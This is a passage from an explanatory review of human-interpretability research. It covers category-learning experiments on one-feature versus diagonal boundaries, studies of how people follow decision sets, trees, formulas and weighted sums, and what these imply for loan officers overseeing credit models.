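Nearly all of these learners had to discover the boundary themselves, but Rosedahl and colleagues told some of their participants what it was. They showed 58 students striped disks that varied in the width and tilt of the stripes. At the start, they told half the conjunction group that disks with thick, tilted stripes belonged in category A, and about half the diagonal group that category A contained disks whose stripes were "more thick than tilted". Both subgroups saw a short reminder of their rule after every mistake.

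Telling students the conjunction raised their accuracy in the last 50 trials from 65% to 82%. By the end, 13 of the 14 students who had been told seemed to be using a conjunction, compared with 3 of the 13 who had to find it themselves. For the diagonal, accuracy was 80% with or without the instruction. The groups were small because the pandemic stopped the study at 58 of a planned 104 participants. The evidence that instruction helps with the conjunction is still strong, and the evidence that it makes no difference to the diagonal is moderate.

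A robot able to measure both features could follow the diagonal instruction perfectly, as Rosedahl and colleagues note, but a person can't, because it requires judging whether a stripe is more thick than tilted, and thickness and tilt have no common unit. The students also received no numbers, so those learning the conjunction still had to find out how thick a stripe had to be to count as thick, but they could do that one feature at a time.

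This limits how far the result applies to the lender. "Income exceeds debt" is also a diagonal boundary, but income and debt are both scored out of 100, so anyone can compare a 60 with a 55 directly.

### How do researchers know which strategy someone used?

Accuracy alone can't reveal a person's strategy, since different strategies can produce similar scores. Most researchers in this field therefore use decision-bound analysis, which works backwards from the answers. They start with several candidate boundaries, typically a cut-off on either feature, a diagonal, sometimes a conjunction, and random guessing. For each candidate they find the position that makes the person's answers most probable, allowing for some error in perception. A more flexible boundary will fit better by luck, so they add a penalty for complexity, usually through the Bayesian information criterion:

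BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the candidate model, N is the number of answers, and L is the probability of those answers under the model. The candidate with the lowest score is selected. With 100 answers, each extra quantity adds a penalty of about 4.6 points. A one-feature boundary has up to two adjustable quantities, a diagonal has three, and a conjunction has four.

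Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2018), in *Due process in dual process*, tested this method on simulated people with preset strategies. In a diagonal task, it correctly identified 83% of those using a diagonal but only 48% of those using a conjunction. It misclassified another 38% of the conjunction users as using a diagonal, and so would have mistaken their rule-following for implicit learning. In a one-feature task, it classified 98% of simulated diagonal users as one-feature users. A steep diagonal between two well-separated clouds can give the same answers as a vertical line, and the penalty then favours the simpler model.

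Edmunds, Milton and Wills reproduced the main results of the 2014 deferred-feedback study, including the strategies its analysis had found, using only simulated people who followed rules. They chose these simulated people by trial and error to match the published figures, so this shows only that rules could explain the results. An earlier experiment by the same group provides some evidence from real learners. A substantial number of the people whom the method had classified as implicit learners described using an explicit rule.

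The choice of candidate models can completely change the conclusion. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) taught 62 students to sort lines of varying length and tilt into four categories separated by diagonal boundaries. After 400 training trials, the students took a test that mixed familiar lines with 125 new ones, mostly from the corners of the chart of length against tilt, where training had included few or no examples. The students heard only "Okay" after sorting each new line, so they could not learn from the new lines.

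The corners matter because that is where different strategies give different answers. Suppose category A contains the shortest lines and category B the steepest. A student can do well in training with the rules "very short means A" and "very steep means B", because hardly any training lines are both very short and very steep. Given such a line, a student using those rules has to guess between A and B, while a student with a diagonal boundary will choose whichever category's region is closer. Several students did guess in this way.

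Donkin and colleagues compared 27 models, including many more rules than usual, and counted a student as a clear case only if one class of model had a probability above 0.9. They found that 30 students (48%) combined the features, as the task was designed to require, 18 (29%) used rules, and 14 (23%) were unclear. The usual procedure, with fewer models, no corner lines and no unclear category, would have classified 55 of the 62 students (89%) as combining the features. When they replaced the BIC with another common criterion that penalizes complexity less, the order reversed, with 34 students clearly using rules and 18 combining the features.

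Donkin and colleagues also see a problem here for the single-system view, because a model based only on resemblance to stored examples fitted many students badly. People evidently classify in more than one way, but a single learning system could support several strategies, so this doesn't show that they have two systems.

### Falling back on one feature

Many people never learn the diagonal boundary. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), people sorted tones by duration and pitch. In the diagonal task, 45% relied on only one feature. Among those who also had to remember four digits on each trial, 68% did, and nobody used a diagonal. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 89% in the one-feature task, but the one-feature task was very easy because short tones lasted about 200 milliseconds and long ones about 900.

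Ashby describes two cases in which people were especially persistent in using one-feature rules. In the first, the two categories overlapped so much that even a perfect diagonal boundary would have been right only 69% of the time, and the best one-feature rule 56%. After 2,400 trials, about 70% of the participants still used a one-feature rule, though the study had only ten participants. In the second, the ideal boundary was vertical in the upper part of the chart and diagonal in the lower part. A one-feature rule was right 90% of the time, and learners could have reached 100% by also using the second feature in the lower part. Only 2 of 53 people appeared to switch strategies in this way, and a simple one-feature rule was by far the most common strategy.

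These counts come from decision-bound analysis, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the general tendency is well supported, and it matches people's preference for using a single feature when they get no feedback.

The persistence of one-feature rules is hard to explain under COVIS, because its formula implies that control should pass easily between the systems, even from one trial to the next. Ashby, who helped create the theory, now rejects that part of it. Of the alternatives he simulated, only those that made switching difficult matched all his test cases. In these models, people give up on rules only when the rules are working badly and the implicit system is already working reasonably well. Someone whose rule is right nine times out of ten may therefore never look for a better one.

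Others use both features and still follow a rule, as Donkin and colleagues' students did when they combined cut-offs on length and tilt. In *What's in a Rule*, LaShell (2010) tested whether a rule can also be a diagonal boundary, where people weigh two features together instead of judging them one after the other. In four experiments, he varied whether the features were easy to attend to separately and whether they were commensurate, meaning that people could compare them on a common scale. He found evidence for diagonal rules when the features were commensurate. This fits the failure of Rosedahl and colleagues' instruction about thickness and tilt, which have no common scale, and suggests that some diagonal boundaries can be explicit rules.

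### What counts as a single feature?

A boundary is vertical or diagonal only relative to the chart's axes, which the researcher chooses. Learners may perceive the stimulus along different dimensions.

Psychologists call two dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as with the size of a shape and the tilt of a line inside it. Dimensions are integral if people tend to perceive them as a whole, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour. Someone who can't isolate saturation from brightness can't judge colours by saturation alone, even though a cut-off on saturation formally uses only one feature.

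People can also perceive two measurements as one. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky had worried that this might happen with the rectangles of dots, and the total number of dots is an obvious candidate for that single measurement. In Experiments 3a and 3b, the diagonal separated small, sparse rectangles from large, dense ones. The formulas that Edmunds and colleagues used to draw the rectangles imply that a cut-off on the number of dots would sort more than 90% of them correctly. This might help explain why people did well on that diagonal with immediate feedback, though not why they did much worse when feedback was delayed.

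People can learn new dimensions, apparently quite fast. Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly during category learning*, expected that people would need long practice with an unfamiliar dimension before they could use it in a rule. They gave one group extensive training with a new dimension and another none, then taught both categories based on it. But in two experiments, both groups behaved like rule learners. In a third, less than an hour of earlier practice gave people a substantial advantage on a task that demanded deliberate control.

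The lender's weighted sum approves an applicant when debt divided by income is less than 1. That boundary is a diagonal to a trainee who looks at income and debt separately, but a cut-off on one number to an experienced loan officer who has learned to think in debt-to-income ratios. An overseer's training and the way a screen presents the case may therefore determine whether a boundary is easy to learn.

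### Using a boundary without being able to state it

Suppose a loan officer has worked alongside a vendor's secret model for years and can predict most of its decisions. These experiments suggest that the officer may be relying on a boundary without being able to put it into words. If asked for the rule, the officer might say "it turns down people with low incomes", because one-feature rules are the kind that come to mind. In user studies, some people predict a model correctly but misdescribe its rule.

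Applying these experiments to overseers is a fairly long inference. Most of the learners never saw the rule, and those whom Rosedahl and colleagues told about the diagonal got a verbal description without numbers. An overseer with the printed weights could do the arithmetic. Few of the experiments asked people to describe what they were doing, and when Edmunds, Milton and Wills's group did ask, many supposedly implicit learners reported a rule. The stimuli were also lines, dots and stripes, which people judge by eye, while an overseer usually sees an applicant's income as a number.

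An experienced officer may describe a model's boundary wrongly and still predict its decisions, so it is better to test the officer's predictions than to rely on the description. The most useful test cases are unusual ones on which the likely rules disagree, such as the corners of the chart that Donkin and colleagues used. For this lender, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 would be a good choice, because the income cut-off would refuse the loan and the weighted sum would approve it.

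## How many rules and conditions can people follow when the model is in front of them?

A loan officer who has the lender's rules on a card only has to apply them, which is easy if the card has two lines and presumably hopeless if it has two thousand. Several research teams have tested sizes in between by giving people rules, tables, trees or formulas to use and recording their mistakes and, usually, the time they took.

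### Decision sets for aliens

A group from Harvard and Google Brain ran the most detailed experiments, which used decision sets, in two rounds. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and gave them a wider range of tasks.

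Participants read that a machine-learning system had learned what various aliens liked to eat, or which medicines suited their symptoms. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or medicine, or on earlier questions. The screen showed a few facts about the alien, a set of rules, and a dictionary that listed, for instance, which foods were grains. Under one rule, an alien that was calm, or that was nodding on a sunny day, got spices, or vegetables with grains. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length and wording exactly.

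Lage and colleagues set three tasks. In simulation, people chose a food or medicine that the rules allowed for an alien. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, and they said whether the alien would now feel differently about the recommendation. Narayanan and colleagues had used only verification, which is less than an audit because people checked the recommendation only against the system's own rules.

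In both rounds, the researchers varied the complexity of the rules in three ways. They made the rules longer, with up to ten lines and up to five items in the part of each line that gave the recommendation. They also repeated the same conditions in more lines and introduced new concepts. In one set of rules, an alien that was checking the news or coughing counted as "windy", and a later line used that word. For comparison, they left the concept unnamed in other sets and wrote out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed.

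The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The first figure in each pair is for recipes and the second for medicine.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
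| Leaving concepts unnamed | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most per item. Lage and colleagues estimated that, over the whole range they tested, new concepts added about 20 seconds and length added about 10, while the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that designers of decision sets, who often try to reduce the overlap between rules, should worry more about length and new concepts.

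The evidence that extra concepts add more difficulty than extra length is weaker than it looks. The study's design made concepts more work, because people needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Also, in the first round, going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as going from one concept to five (18 to 34 seconds).

People were also slower when a concept was named than when it was written out in full, which neither team had expected. With a named concept, the reader has to check both the line that defines it and the line that uses it. But these concepts were arbitrary, and people met them only once. A loan officer who has used the phrase "thin credit file" every day for years probably doesn't need to look it up.

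Complexity had little effect on accuracy. In the second round, no kind of complexity changed it by a statistically significant amount. In the first, people working on medicine made slightly more mistakes as the rules got longer and slightly fewer as the number of concepts rose, perhaps because they had to read more carefully.

This is partly a result of how the researchers ran the experiments. They told people to put accuracy before speed and set no time limit. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people in the second round. In pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. An officer with forty applications to clear before lunch may be closer to the people in the pilots. If so, a complicated rule would lead the officer to make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

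The type of question did affect accuracy. In the second round's experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and their odds of being right were about a fifth as high. Random guessing would get half the counterfactual questions right, so the real gap in understanding is probably wider. Lage and colleagues think that people first simulated the original case and then had to do more work to answer the counterfactual question.

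People learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules, but this advantage also seems to disappear when they can read the rules. In the pilot studies, there was no significant difference between the two when people had the rules on screen. No question in the main verification task depended on telling "or" from "exactly one of", so these experiments don't show whether a printed exclusive-or is as easy to use as it looks.

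### Tables, trees and written rules

The same logic can be laid out in several ways. A decision table is a grid that gives the answer for each combination of conditions, usually with exactly one entry applying to any case. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared such tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. Using credit-scoring models, business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

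The students were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. So accuracy can fall as models grow, even though it stayed steady in the alien experiments.

The students may have done best with tables because they could stop once they found the matching entry, whereas with a list of rules they may have had to check whether another rule also applied. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of entries in a table unless some can be merged. The students were new to all the formats, so the result may be weak evidence about people who read trees professionally.

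In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists on small trees that sorted animals into groups such as mammals, birds and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves (end points). All 69 participants did the classification task, and 52 went on to the remaining tasks.

| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers |
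|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say where the tree puts an animal | 97.6% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Explain | Say which features must change, and which must stay the same, for the tree to put the animal in another class | 87.7% |
| Discover | Find the unusual feature of a few members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% |

Classifying is forward simulation, and explaining is the harder version of counterfactual simulation. Of the four tasks, discovery is the closest to an audit, because people had to search the tree for an odd group of cases without being told where it was. Experts got 89% of the discovery questions right and students 64%, though the two groups did equally well at validating statements. Testing students on ordinary simulation could therefore mislead us about how well professional overseers would find exceptions,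 and testing professionals on finding exceptions is just as likely to mislead us about how well students would do at ordinary simulation.

People slowed down most consistently when they had to read further down the tree to answer the question. The total number of endpoints mattered less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top. They also found that people were slower and less accurate at checking negative statements than positive ones, and that this had a larger effect than the size or depth of the tree. Designers should therefore rewrite conditions such as "Not without two late payments".

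Unlike the aliens, the animals were familiar. Anyone who knows about penguins could guess a bird's rare property without reading the tree, so 72.8% may overstate how well people can find exceptions in a model of something less familiar.

### Formulas

Trees and rules need only comparisons, while a formula can contain almost any operation. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random formulas and asked people multiple-choice questions about them online. In a typical simulation question, people saw (5x + 1) / cos(y − 3.14), with x = 8 and y = 6.28, and picked the closest of four answers. The correct value is −41. Other questions tested decomposability, for example by asking whether a formula was defined for every value of one feature within some interval. Students, academics and readers of online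 maths forums sent in 334 responses, with eight answers each.

Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence to get a score out of 100, and fitted an equation that predicts the score from four properties of the formula:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the total count of features, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, powers and square roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to the result of another.

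By this equation, the sum of ten features (size 19, with 9 operations) scores 70.8, while the sine of the cosine of a single feature (size 3) scores about 66. Judging the formulas by length alone would put them in the wrong order.

The equation is only a rough guide. It accounts for about half of the variation in scores and is off by 26% on average. It also combines simulation and decomposability in a single score. People choosing between −41 and 410 don't need to calculate exactly, so long sums probably look easier than they would be for an officer who has to know which side of a cut-off an applicant falls on. The ranking of operations is more believable, since few people can calculate a cosine in their heads.

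### How many variables can a person consider together?

A long list of rules takes time to read, but the reader can work through it line by line. Some problems can't be split up this way, and for those the limit on what people can follow seems to be much lower.

In *How many variables can humans process* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical charts. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic, and participants chose the wording that described it correctly. In one problem, the chart showed that people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference was stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, a third feature, such as icing, would change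 how much the flavour alters that effect. A five-way interaction requires the reader to relate five features at once.

Halford and colleagues controlled for the amount of reading by comparing a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars and about as many words. They made a similar comparison for four-way interactions.

Halford and colleagues found that people were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The researchers conclude that four related variables are about the most a person can process together. The sample was small and the task was unusual, but the participants had more practice at it than most overseers would, so the limit for overseers is unlikely to be higher.

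UQ News (2005), the University of Queensland's news service, reported that Halford's team worried about workers who reach the limit. They may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest under time pressure and when unusual combinations of circumstances are likely. The learners who settled for a rule about one feature did something similar. An overseer's simplified version of a model will give the wrong answer on unusual combinations.

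A decision tree avoids the limit by asking about one feature at a time. Suppose a lender records five yes-or-no features of each applicant and approves the loan if an odd number of them are true. This is Type VI extended from three features to five, and the effect of each feature depends on all the others. A tree for this rule needs 31 questions and has 32 endings. But an officer with the tree on paper answers only five questions for any applicant, and can forget each answer after following the branch because their place in the tree records it. The officer can therefore predict every decision without relating all five features or noticing that approval depends on an odd number being true.

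As with any large tree, the short path helps only with single cases. If a manager asks how owning a home affects an application, the officer has to compare branches across the tree and work out how the effect changes with the other four facts. Halford's participants could not solve this problem when it was presented in a bar chart, and here it is spread over 31 questions. Even in Piltaver's much simpler trees, people were far better at following a path than at finding an exception.

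### Is a model interpretable if every decision has a short explanation?

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) propose a definition of interpretability that can be checked mathematically, without an experiment. (A DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is a list of conjunctions joined by "or", much like a decision set in which every rule leads to approval.) As in the work of Barceló and colleagues, an explanation is a set of the case's features that is enough to determine the decision, but here no feature in the set can be left out. A classifier meets the standard for a given number k if every decision it can make has an explanation of at most k features. A family of models is interpretable if the same k works for all its members.

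For the lender's conjunction, k is 2 because explaining an approval requires both conditions. It is also 2 for the two-out-of-three rule of Type IV, because any two features that agree determine the result, although a decision tree for that rule sometimes has to test all three.

The definition also guarantees that some small change will flip any decision, provided the model ever gives both answers. If the lender refuses one applicant and approves another, at most k features settle the approval, so giving the refused applicant the same values for those features must turn the refusal into an approval. But a model whose decisions flip with a small change may still need long explanations. Under the odd-number rule, changing any one fact flips the decision, yet every explanation must include all the facts.

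Any decision tree that needs at most k questions to decide a case meets the standard. Weighted sums as a family don't, because the number of features needed to settle a decision can grow with the number of features in the model. Cooper and colleagues also describe a new family of rule lists that meets the standard. On eleven datasets, these lists predicted about as accurately as trees with the same k.

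Short explanations can still belong to a long model. Imagine a lender that asks for documents in three groups:

- proof of identity: a passport, driving licence or identity card
- proof of income: a payslip, tax return or employer's letter
- proof of address: a utility bill, lease or bank statement

The lender approves anyone who supplies at least one document from each group. The explanation for an approval is three documents, one from each group, such as a passport, a payslip and a lease. The explanation for a refusal is that all three documents from one group are missing. No decision needs more than three features to explain it, so k is 3.

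Written as a list of rules, the approvals take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines, such as "passport, payslip and lease" and "passport, payslip and utility bill", with 81 conditions in all. No line can be dropped, because for each one there is an applicant who has only those three documents. Four groups of four documents need 256 lines, and five groups of five need 3,125. Cooper and colleagues prove that a classifier that meets the standard never needs more than k^k lines (k multiplied by itself k times), however many features it has, so these lists are the longest possible for k = 3, 4 and 5.

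The lender's policy is simple enough to state in one sentence, and a list of the refusals has only three lines. The 27-line version is just one way of writing it down. Naming three concepts, such as "proof of identity", would reduce it to three definitions and one rule. Naming concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments, but there it didn't spare them two dozen lines of reading, as it would here. Those experiments therefore can't show which version an officer would find quicker.

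Cooper and colleagues tested how accurately their models predicted, without human participants. The definition assumes that an explanation of k features is easy to understand if k is small, but doesn't specify how small. Halford's limit doesn't supply that number, because the three documents in an explanation are separate conditions that a person can check one by one. Five or six might therefore be quite manageable.

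Somebody has to find an explanation before anyone can read it. Cooper and colleagues treat finding it as a separate question about computers, but an officer with only the printed list has to find it by eye. To confirm a refusal from the 27 approval rules, the officer must rule out all 27, or notice that they all require some proof of identity and that the applicant has none. An officer who receives the explanation from a computer still has to trust it or check that no combination of the other six documents would have been enough.

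The definition also does not test whether people can predict the decision on a new applicant, find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, or check the whole policy for anything unacceptable. Suppose someone deleted the line "identity card, employer's letter and lease" from the list by mistake. Every remaining approval would keep its three-document explanation, so an officer checking approvals would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

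## Are weighted sums easier or harder to follow than rules?

Several teams have tested people on both decision trees and weighted sums, and neither was consistently easier to follow. Following one path through a tree seems to take less work than calculating a weighted sum, but a list of weights makes it easier to see whether each feature counts for or against an applicant.

### A flowchart against a worksheet

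Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in its middle layer. Each person received the three in random order and worked out each model's answer to one case. The researchers then asked a "what if" question, in which they changed one feature of the case and asked for the new answer.

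The table counts correct answers from the 930 people who passed a check on simple addition and said they had really tried. Someone guessing would be right about half the time on either question.

| Model | Forward simulation | "What if" question | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

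People did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression on both questions. Logistic regression had a statistically significant lead over the neural network only on the "what if" question, where people using the network did no better than chance.

The datasets should have put the trees at a disadvantage. Slack and colleagues created datasets with two, three or five features that every model could classify perfectly. Logistic regression can do that only if one flat boundary separates the classes. They rotated three of the four datasets, which tilts the boundary away from the axes, as with the rotated clouds in the category-learning experiments. A weighted sum can represent a tilted boundary with different weights, but a tree has to approximate it in steps. One tree that used only two features had a path with ten comparisons.

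To measure difficulty in a way that applies to any model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. Each comparison in a tree takes three operations (fetching the feature's value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with the cut-off), and the end of the path adds two. In the same tree, a case that passes through five comparisons takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. Within a given logistic regression or neural network, every case takes the same number of operations.

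People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The logistic regressions had a narrow range of counts that did not overlap with the networks' range, so this experiment can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of length.

The way the models were displayed probably explains part of the trees' lead. People saw the tree as a flowchart. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying numbers such as −218 by weights such as 0.2 and adding up the results and a constant. Then they had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), with a suggestion to paste the formula into a search engine, and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This last calculation was unnecessary because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least 0. A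 worksheet that ended with "answer yes unless the total is negative" would have been shorter and much less intimidating.

The "what if" page for logistic regression also displayed each person's earlier arithmetic, including any mistakes, and had no blanks for a new attempt. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people never understood the worksheets. Their result is good evidence that untrained people find a flowchart easier than this kind of long-hand arithmetic, but weaker evidence that a flowchart is easier for an officer whose screen adds up the total.

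### Wine and mushrooms

Rawshan and colleagues displayed the weights beside bars showing how high or low each feature was, and let people estimate. Under these conditions, which display was better depended on the data.

The main experiment had 340 online participants, not counting another 300 who failed questions about the instructions. People predicted how a small neural network would classify wines, from six chemical measurements, or mushrooms, from six physical features. The classes were labeled only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms helped little. Some people saw a decision tree, some saw weights, and a third group saw one or the other at random. Each person made 40 forward predictions, learning the network's real answer after each, and then tried 40 times to flip the network's answer by changing one feature. The explanation was on screen in only some trials.

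In the earlier interviews with 24 students, the researchers had identified seven strategies. Three were for forward simulation:

- Approximate calculation: multiply the larger weights by the feature values, ignore the small ones, and judge whether the total is positive. Students found this hard when the total was close to zero.
- Feature attribution: skip the multiplication, look at which bars are long, and remember whether each feature pushes towards Type 1 or Type 2.
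- Tree traversal: start at the top and follow the branches.

The other four were for counterfactual simulation. Some students divided the distance from the cut-off by a weight, and some moved a feature across a cut-off in the tree. Others made a rough guess from their general sense of the weights, or repeated an earlier change whether or not it suited the new case.

The researchers chose cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90% on forward simulation. People with the tree on screen scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both. The scores of people given weights did not differ significantly on either dataset between having the weights on screen and working from memory.

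Trees did better than weights on mushrooms with the explanation visible (78.7% against 65.6%), but weights did better than trees on wine from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did well on mushrooms because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves and the mushroom features had less linear effects. The size of the explanation made no significant difference, though they compared only trees two or three levels deep and lists of three or six weights.

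People were much worse at finding a change that would flip the answer. On wine they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees, and on mushrooms the displays did not differ significantly. The task differs from Slack's "what if" question, in which the researchers supplied the change and people with trees did as well as they had on the original case. The percentages for forward and counterfactual simulation also aren't directly comparable, because changing a feature at random doesn't have the 50% chance of success that guessing the answer does.

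The wine result understates how well trees would work for an overseer whose model really is a tree. Rawshan and colleagues counted a change as successful only if it flipped the neural network's answer, and the tree only approximated that network. Someone who moved a wine's alcohol level slightly past the tree's cut-off might flip the tree's answer but not the network's. People with trees did tend to make smaller changes, perhaps because they remembered the exact cut-offs.

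### How CoXAM simulates a person

To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person who uses weights or trees. It makes a forward prediction from weights roughly as follows.

1. A controller picks a strategy, a level of effort and a set of features to consider. The controller is a small neural network that the researchers trained by trial and error, first on other datasets.
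2. If the weights are off the screen, the simulation has to retrieve them from memory. Each past use of a weight adds 1/√t to its strength, where t is the time since that use, so a use 4 seconds ago adds 1/2 and a use 100 seconds ago adds 1/10. The simulation takes the logarithm of the total, subtracts a penalty for details that don't match the request, and adds random noise. If the result falls below a personal threshold, retrieval fails.
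3. The simulation multiplies weights by feature values and measures how strongly the products agree. The evidence is the size of their sum divided by the sum of their sizes. For products of +300, +200 and −50, it is 450/550, or 0.82. For +300, −200 and −50, it is only 50/550, or 0.09.
4. A standard formula from psychology turns the evidence into an answer and a response time. If e is the evidence, a the effort and s the person's mental noise, the chance of giving the answer that the sum supports is 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/s²)). With a and s both set to 1, the two examples give 84% and 55%. The simulation also answers at random on 5% of trials, and it adds a second for each number read and two seconds for each calculation.
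5. The strategy's value is the chance of being right minus a penalty for the time taken. The controller uses this value to make better choices on later trials.

Feature attribution replaces the printed weights with rough ones. Each starts at +1 or −1, matching the real weight's sign, and shifts a little whenever the simulation receives the network's answer. For a tree, the simulation has to retrieve each comparison's feature, cut-off and branches. The evidence is then stronger the further the case lies from the cut-offs along its path.

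For counterfactual simulation, CoXAM uses a simpler procedure. With weights, it chooses a feature, usually one with a large weight, and calculates how much to change it. With a tree, it chooses a comparison on the path and moves the feature just past the cut-off. It can also repeat an earlier change.

Rawshan and colleagues adjusted three settings to match each participant. For forward simulation, these were the memory threshold, the mental noise and the cost of time. Across twelve combinations of dataset, display and test condition, the simulated accuracy was typically within 2 percentage points of the human average. For counterfactual simulation, it was typically within about 5.5 points. The match is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the settings to the same people's answers. A harder test would be to predict how new people do with a new kind of explanation.

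CoXAM adds a possible explanation for why people did well or badly. In the simulations, approximate calculation was right only 48.1% of the time on wine, where the numbers are large and awkward, while feature attribution was right 73.3% of the time. On mushrooms, where the numbers are smaller, calculation was right more often than feature attribution (62.7% against 52.8%). So if a designer wants people to use weights, rescaling the features first might help.

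The mismatch between tree and network also mattered in the simulations. On the wine data, with the tree visible, moving a feature past a cut-off flipped the tree's own answer 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. The tree's answer didn't always flip, partly because a new branch can lead to the same answer as the old one. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the tree group's counterfactual attempts to repeating an earlier change, which was quick and usually wrong. These are inferences from a fitted model, not direct observations of how the 340 participants chose their strategies.

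### Why did people remember the weights better?

An officer using a tree from memory has to remember its comparisons in order. If they forget the first cut-off, they may take the wrong branch, and what they remember about the right one won't help. A full tree three levels deep has seven comparisons, each with a feature, a cut-off and a position. A list of six weights has six numbers in no particular order, and an officer who forgets all the numbers can still get many cases right by remembering which features count for approval and which count against.

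Feedback probably helped too. If wines with high sulphates turn out to be Type 2 more often than expected, a person can give sulphates a bit more weight, as one student described doing. A wrong answer from a half-remembered tree doesn't show which cut-off is wrong. The test from memory therefore also partly tested learning from examples, and the weights may have given people a better starting point.

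On mushrooms, people may have lost little accuracy when the weights were removed because their accuracy was already low. With the weights in front of them, they scored only 65.6%, barely better than others did with a tree from memory. The wine result is stronger evidence for weights, because the 72.3% people scored from memory is close to what people scored while looking at a tree.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply find one-feature rules easiest. People who learn categories from examples usually try such rules first and have more trouble with diagonal boundaries. Every comparison in a tree is a one-feature rule, so the tree should have been more memorable. But people also have to remember the order in which to apply a tree's rules.

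The students' comments suggest another way to reconcile the findings. One student mainly used the mushrooms' width and height, remembering that one had a negative weight and the other a positive one. Another handled counterfactual questions by changing the width, the most influential feature, until the answer seemed likely to flip. People can reduce a weighted sum to its one or two largest weights and still be right fairly often. The preference for simple rules may therefore help people follow weighted sums, though an officer who takes this shortcut will be wrong about applicants for whom the smaller weights together change the decision.

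### From a weight to a probability

In the tasks described so far, people only had to name a class. Many lenders also want a probability, such as the risk that an applicant will default. Logistic regression produces one by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so the effect of a weight on the probability depends on the applicant's starting probability.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, whose risk is 10%, and Bob, whose risk is 25%. One feature has a weight of 1.61, so raising it by one unit multiplies a person's odds by 5. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Alice's odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56, a risk of about 36%. Bob's rise from 0.33 to 1.67, a risk of about 62%. If high risk starts at 50%, the same change makes Bob high-risk but not Alice.

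Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase to see whether they could judge such effects, and analysed 36 responses. Each question gave the weights of a logistic model with two features, its output for one case, and a change to one feature. Respondents predicted whether the output would rise or fall and by roughly how much. They answered the same questions about a straightened version of the model, in which each extra unit of a feature changes the probability by the same amount until the probability reaches 0 or 1. For the weight of 1.61, that amount is 0.31 for both Alice and Bob.

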